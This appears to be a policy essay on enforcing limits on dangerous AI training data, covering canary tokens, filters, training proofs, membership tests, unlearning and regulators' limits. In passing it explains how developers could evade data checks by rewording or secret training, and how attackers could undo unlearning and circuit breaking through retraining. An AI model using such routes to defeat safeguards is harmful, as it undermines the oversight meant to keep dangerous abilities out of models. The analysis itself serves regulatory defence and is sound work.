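A canary token is a unique string of characters added to a document so that its presence can be detected later. Under Hausenloy and colleagues' scheme, people who publish dangerous information would add tokens to it and register them with a regulator, which would privately tell developers which tokens to look for. Developers would have to scan their training data and exclude any document containing a token. If a model could later reproduce a token, the regulator would have evidence that the developer had failed to exclude the document.

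AI researchers have already tried this with test questions, and the results are discouraging. In 2022, researchers added a canary string to BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, so that developers could keep the tests out of training data. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, several leading models have since reproduced the string, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Google chooses not to filter by the string and instead looks for the test questions themselves. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defends this approach as stronger because it also catches copies that lack the string.

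The string also appears in blog posts about AI testing, so a model that reproduces it may never have been trained on the tests. Similarly, if people quoted a token outside the document it was meant to protect, a regulator couldn't be sure that a model reproducing the token had been trained on that document.

Canary tokens do even less against a developer who wants the data. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that they work only if developers know about them and choose to respect them. *LexiMark* (2025) notes that random strings stand out from normal text, so basic cleaning can remove them. An attacker could even search the web for a well-known token to find dangerous documents.

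Newer markers are harder to notice. *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to reword a text before its owner publishes it, choosing a version to which a second model assigns about the same probability as the original. A tester later checks whether a suspect model assigns that version an unusually high probability. This worked even when the marked text made up less than 0.001% of the training data. However, the tester needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to words, which a company may not reveal.

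*Leave No TRACE* (2025) presents a way to mark data so that testers can tell from a model's answers alone whether the model was fine-tuned on it. The method raised no false alarms in 12 tests on models that had not seen the data. This is encouraging but not enough to support an accusation, because a method that raised false alarms in one out of five such tests would still pass all 12 about 7% of the time.

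Both methods change the wording of a text, so they don't suit the mutation file, which is mostly numbers. The laboratory could instead add a few rows of invented mutations, as mapmakers have added fictional streets to catch people who copy their maps. If each approved user's copy had different invented rows, the laboratory could tell whose copy had leaked. However, it might not be able to detect those few rows in a model trained on the file, and a thief with two copies could compare them and delete the differences.

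### What a filter misses

A law could also require developers to filter their training data, but dangerous documents are hard to pick out when they are rare. Suppose 10,000 of a developer's billion documents are dangerous, and its filter catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The filter would miss 500 dangerous documents and flag about 10 million harmless ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged documents would be dangerous.

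The developer could add a second stage that reviews only the flagged documents and keeps those that seem harmless. Suppose this stage rejects 90% of the dangerous documents it reviews and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous documents removed | Dangerous documents left in | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter only | 9,500 | 500 | About 10 million |
| First filter and second review | 8,550 | 1,450 | About 100,000 |

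The second stage saves almost all the harmless documents but nearly triples the number of dangerous ones left in. It also makes human review possible. At one minute per document, one person would need more than 90 years of full-time work to check everything the first filter flagged, but only about a year to check what was still flagged after the second stage.

O'Brien and colleagues faced this trade-off with about 410 million documents. In tests, their keyword filter caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That proportion would be much lower on the open web, where hazardous papers are rarer than in the test collections, of which they made up more than a third. The researchers deliberately set a cautious threshold for the second stage, removing any flagged document that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the second stage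 throughout training hardly changed the results. The model answered 35.3% of hazardous biology questions correctly when it saw the possible answers together, compared with 35.4% under the keyword filter alone.

At Anthropic, adding a second stage made the filter worse. Chen and colleagues had a large language model review what a smaller one had flagged. The large model had scored higher in an earlier test, 0.96 against 0.94 on a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But the model trained on the twice-reviewed data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that test was misleading because it used machine-written documents that did not resemble real web pages.

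A regulator should therefore test a filter on real documents. It could check for false alarms by reading a sample of what the filter removed, but sampling would not work for the dangerous documents the filter missed. In the example, only one in about two million of the documents left by the first filter is dangerous, so a random sample would almost certainly contain none. To measure misses, the regulator could secretly add 1,000 known dangerous documents to a test copy of the dataset and count how many the filter caught.

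A developer can partly make up for a poor filter by setting it to remove more. Rathi and Radford found that even low-quality filters could work well this way if the developer used enough computing power for training, although this also removed more harmless text. *DETER* (2026) also uses some of the removed documents during training to suppress what the model learns about the subject. If the filter wrongly removes a useful document, the developer may then also train the model against its contents. The paper's experiments used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, in models of up to about one billion parameters, and did not vary the quality of the filter.

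Dangerous output does not prove that a developer failed to filter its training data. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained only on pictures that a filter had labelled safe still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time, and the strictest filter reduced this only to 13.6%. Fine-tuning the models on safe pictures then raised the rate. Regulators enforcing a filtering rule should therefore assess the filter itself, and a separate rule should cover what the finished model can do.

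### Reports and proof of training data

Regulators can also ask developers what data they used. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Hausenloy and colleagues propose going further and making large developers and data sellers disclose the datasets themselves to a government auditor. Singhal objects that the existing rules depend on the developer's own account, and the same would be true of this proposal. A developer that had used the mutation file without a permit would leave it out. Reporting still helps, because a false statement is something specific that an employee can expose and the regulator can punish.

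Proof of training data would let a regulator check a developer's account of the data it used. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that each step of training used the declared data and changed the model correctly. It calls fine-tuning the natural place to start, because a developer can change only a small part of the model and leave the rest fixed. That would suit a law on dangerous data, since fine-tuning is also the cheapest way to give a model a dangerous ability. But *OVIG* (2026) describes such proofs as still taking a lot of computation and being hard to use for large models. One earlier system needed almost a second for each update of a model with only 10 million parameters.

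*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a cheaper method. While a model trains, software records a digital fingerprint of the data used in each update and of the model before and after it. The software links these records in a chain that breaks if anyone later changes one. It also repeats some updates, chosen at random, to check that the declared data produces the recorded change.

The tests used models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters and repeated 1% of the updates. In the largest test, training took at most 1.19 times as long as usual. The software detected nearly every attempt to add, replace or leave out data in amounts large enough to corrupt a model. An older statistical method could not reliably detect undeclared additions, which a regulator would most need to find.

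However, the tests spread the undeclared data evenly through training. If a developer used the mutation file in only ten updates, repeating a random 1% of updates would catch it about 10% of the time. A regulator worried about small files would have to demand more checks, which would slow training further.

The method also looks for exact pieces of text, so a developer could evade it by rewording a document or converting the measurements to another scale. The verifier needs access to both the training data and the model to confirm that a developer left something out. A regulator could demand that access, but the public usually could not.

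The largest gap is that the software produces a record only if the developer runs it, so someone who trains a model secretly will leave none. The law could require a valid record before a company sells a virus model or offers it online, and treat a missing record as a reason to investigate. This would restrain companies that want customers, but not a person who plans to use the model privately.

### Testing a finished model

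If there are no training records, a regulator can try to work out from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. Privacy researchers use this method, called a membership inference attack. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that flawed tests overstated how well many published versions of the attack work.

One popular test compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017, which models had trained on, with articles written from 2023 onwards, which they had not. A simple program that counted words, with no access to any model, identified 94.7% of the older articles while misclassifying 5% of the newer ones as older. It did so by recognising the articles' age, without detecting whether a model had trained on them.

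Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from models whose developers had published the exact order of their training data. They took a model partway through training and compared texts it had just been trained on with texts it would be trained on next. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups did not differ in any other way. None of six published methods could tell the groups apart significantly better than chance on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Stronger methods can work, but they require the tester to train many comparison models, which is extremely expensive.

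*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains why it is harder to tell whether a larger model was trained on a particular text. Developers train larger models on more data and repeat each text fewer times, so any single text has less effect on the model. Newer methods therefore combine weak evidence from across a whole dataset.

That approach could work for the mutation file. Before releasing the file to approved users, the laboratory could choose a few hundred measurements at random and keep them secret. If a suspect model predicted the released measurements much better than the secret ones, its developer had probably trained it on the file. Choosing the measurements at random would avoid the flaw in the Wikipedia test.

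Such evidence would justify an inspection but should not be enough for a fine. If a test has a 1% false positive rate, a regulator that used it on 1,000 innocent developers would wrongly accuse about ten of them.

### Removing what a model has learned

Once a regulator establishes that a developer used forbidden data, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without it. This can cost as much as the original training, but it costs less if the developer used the data late in training and saved a version of the model from before that point. O'Brien and colleagues saved their models before a final stage that used one-eleventh of the training text. If the forbidden data had appeared only in that stage, they could have repaired a model for about a tenth of the cost of starting again. A law could require developers to save a version of the model before they add any restricted dataset.

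Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. A developer might train the model to give wrong answers on a subject, or find and disrupt the parts of the model that handle it. Unlearning can appear to work, but the knowledge often returns. Rathi and Radford report that current methods fail after a few steps of further training by an attacker, and that their own filtered models were ten times as resistant to this as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. Chen and colleagues add that unlearning can damage useful abilities while leaving some of the harmful knowledge in place.

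Even innocent changes to a model can undo related safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal response to harmful material. It initially suppressed hazardous knowledge about as well as filtering did, but quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models did not regain the knowledge. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking could stop a model from using dangerous information in a document that a user supplied. Combining the two gave better protection than either alone, although an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied a document could still defeat them.

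Unlearning is more useful when a company runs the model on its own computers, because the company can prevent users from retraining it and can block some requests. A regulator would still struggle to confirm that unlearning had worked. A membership test, which checks whether a model was trained on a given text, cannot show that the text has been removed if it cannot detect the text in an ordinary model.

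The regulator could also order the company to withdraw or destroy the model, as the FTC has done in privacy cases. If the model exists only on the company's computers, the order can end public access within hours. The order fails if the company has published the model's parameters, because anyone who downloaded them can keep using, changing and sharing them. Websites that host models could remove their copies, which would stop casual users but not people who had already downloaded the model. Any check on a model trained with dangerous data therefore has to happen before its developer publishes the parameters.

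### Data made by other models

A developer can get around restrictions on data by training on another model's outputs. Suppose a vaccine company lawfully trains a model on the mutation file and lets approved laboratories query the model. One laboratory asks about 5,000 mutations, saves the predictions, and trains its own model on them. The laboratory's model was never trained on the file, but it may have learned much of what the file contains.

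The draft definition of virus-function data would not cover those 5,000 predictions, because it refers to laboratory measurements. The drafters should add to it predictions from any model trained on restricted data. The company would also have to limit how many questions each user can ask and watch for users who work through the mutations systematically, although several users could still combine their answers.

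Hausenloy and colleagues identify a similar problem inside AI companies. Developers usually add safeguards after the main stage of training, so an earlier version of a model may produce dangerous material that the public version would refuse to produce. The company could then train another model on it. A rule that covers only data from outside suppliers would not apply to this material. Hausenloy and colleagues consider models outside the regulated system the main risk, since these could generate and distribute such data without safeguards. Training methods that need less data would make the problem worse, because a small dataset is easier to create in secret.

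Tests can sometimes reveal that one model learned from another. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) describes a test for whether a developer trained an image model on pictures from a particular generator. The test made no errors in several comparisons, but in another it misclassified 4 of 64 models trained on real pictures. The tester also needs access to the suspected generator. A regulator could require a permit holder to provide that access, but could not require it of an anonymous developer abroad.

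Training on another model's output can also help to remove knowledge. Rathi and Radford cite research in which a new model, trained from scratch to imitate a model that had undergone unlearning, performed as well as one trained only on harmless data. The new model learns only from the old model's output, so it doesn't acquire knowledge that the old model retains but no longer expresses. This might make unlearning more durable, but it requires another training run, which removes much of unlearning's cost advantage.

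### Regulators' money, skills and time

All these checks need people who understand both AI training and the dangerous subject. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that governments would have to build this expertise. In 2024 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff from national privacy regulators in all 27 member states and reported that many regulators lacked the money and people to do their existing work. Proposition 24 gave California's new privacy agency $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation. O'Brien and colleagues' contract for computing power alone came to $476,000, nearly 5% of that sum, and their models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

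Regulators should therefore make developers pay for as much of the checking as possible. Liu and Sharma's method does this well, because the developer pays to record and repeat the updates, while the verifier can check the record on a single processor core. An agency would still need engineers who could tell whether the developer had set up the software honestly, and AI companies can usually pay them much more.

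Cross-border cases take years even when regulators have the necessary skills. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into TikTok's transfers of data to China in September 2021 and announced a €530 million fine in May 2025. Its case against LinkedIn began with a complaint in 2018 and ended with a €310 million fine in October 2024. A developer can release several generations of models in that time, and people can copy a dangerous file in seconds.

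New EU procedural rules, which apply from April 2027, will generally give the lead authority up to 15 months to propose a decision, which can be extended by 12 months in complex cases. This is an improvement but still far too slow for a leak. A law on dangerous data would need emergency orders that take effect within hours, with a court reviewing them soon afterwards.

Large fines can also remain unpaid for years. By late 2024 the Irish commission had imposed more than €3 billion in fines but had collected only about €20 million, less than 1%, mainly because companies can appeal and do not have to pay until a court confirms the fine. Companies may eventually pay much of the money, but they can continue for years before a fine costs them anything except legal fees. An order to stop using a dataset would be more useful if an appeal did not automatically suspend it.

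Companies with no office or assets in a regulator's territory are even harder to punish. The GDPR requires many of them to appoint a representative in the EU, but a company that ignores the law can ignore this duty too. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined Locatefamily.com, a website that publishes people's addresses and telephone numbers, €525,000 for having no representative. European regulators have had trouble collecting fines from Clearview AI, partly because American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines.

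A regulator can still put pressure on businesses within its reach. It can forbid local customers to use a foreign service, order local hosting companies to remove a dataset, or refuse future permits to anyone who deals with the offender. These measures would not stop an anonymous developer abroad who already had the mutation file and didn't want customers or permits.

The laboratory that created a file is much easier to find than the file's copies, because it has a building, staff and funding. Jassi Pannu guesses that the strictest controls would affect dozens of laboratories at most. A small agency could inspect that many every year, before their data leaked, but it could not trace every copy after a leak.
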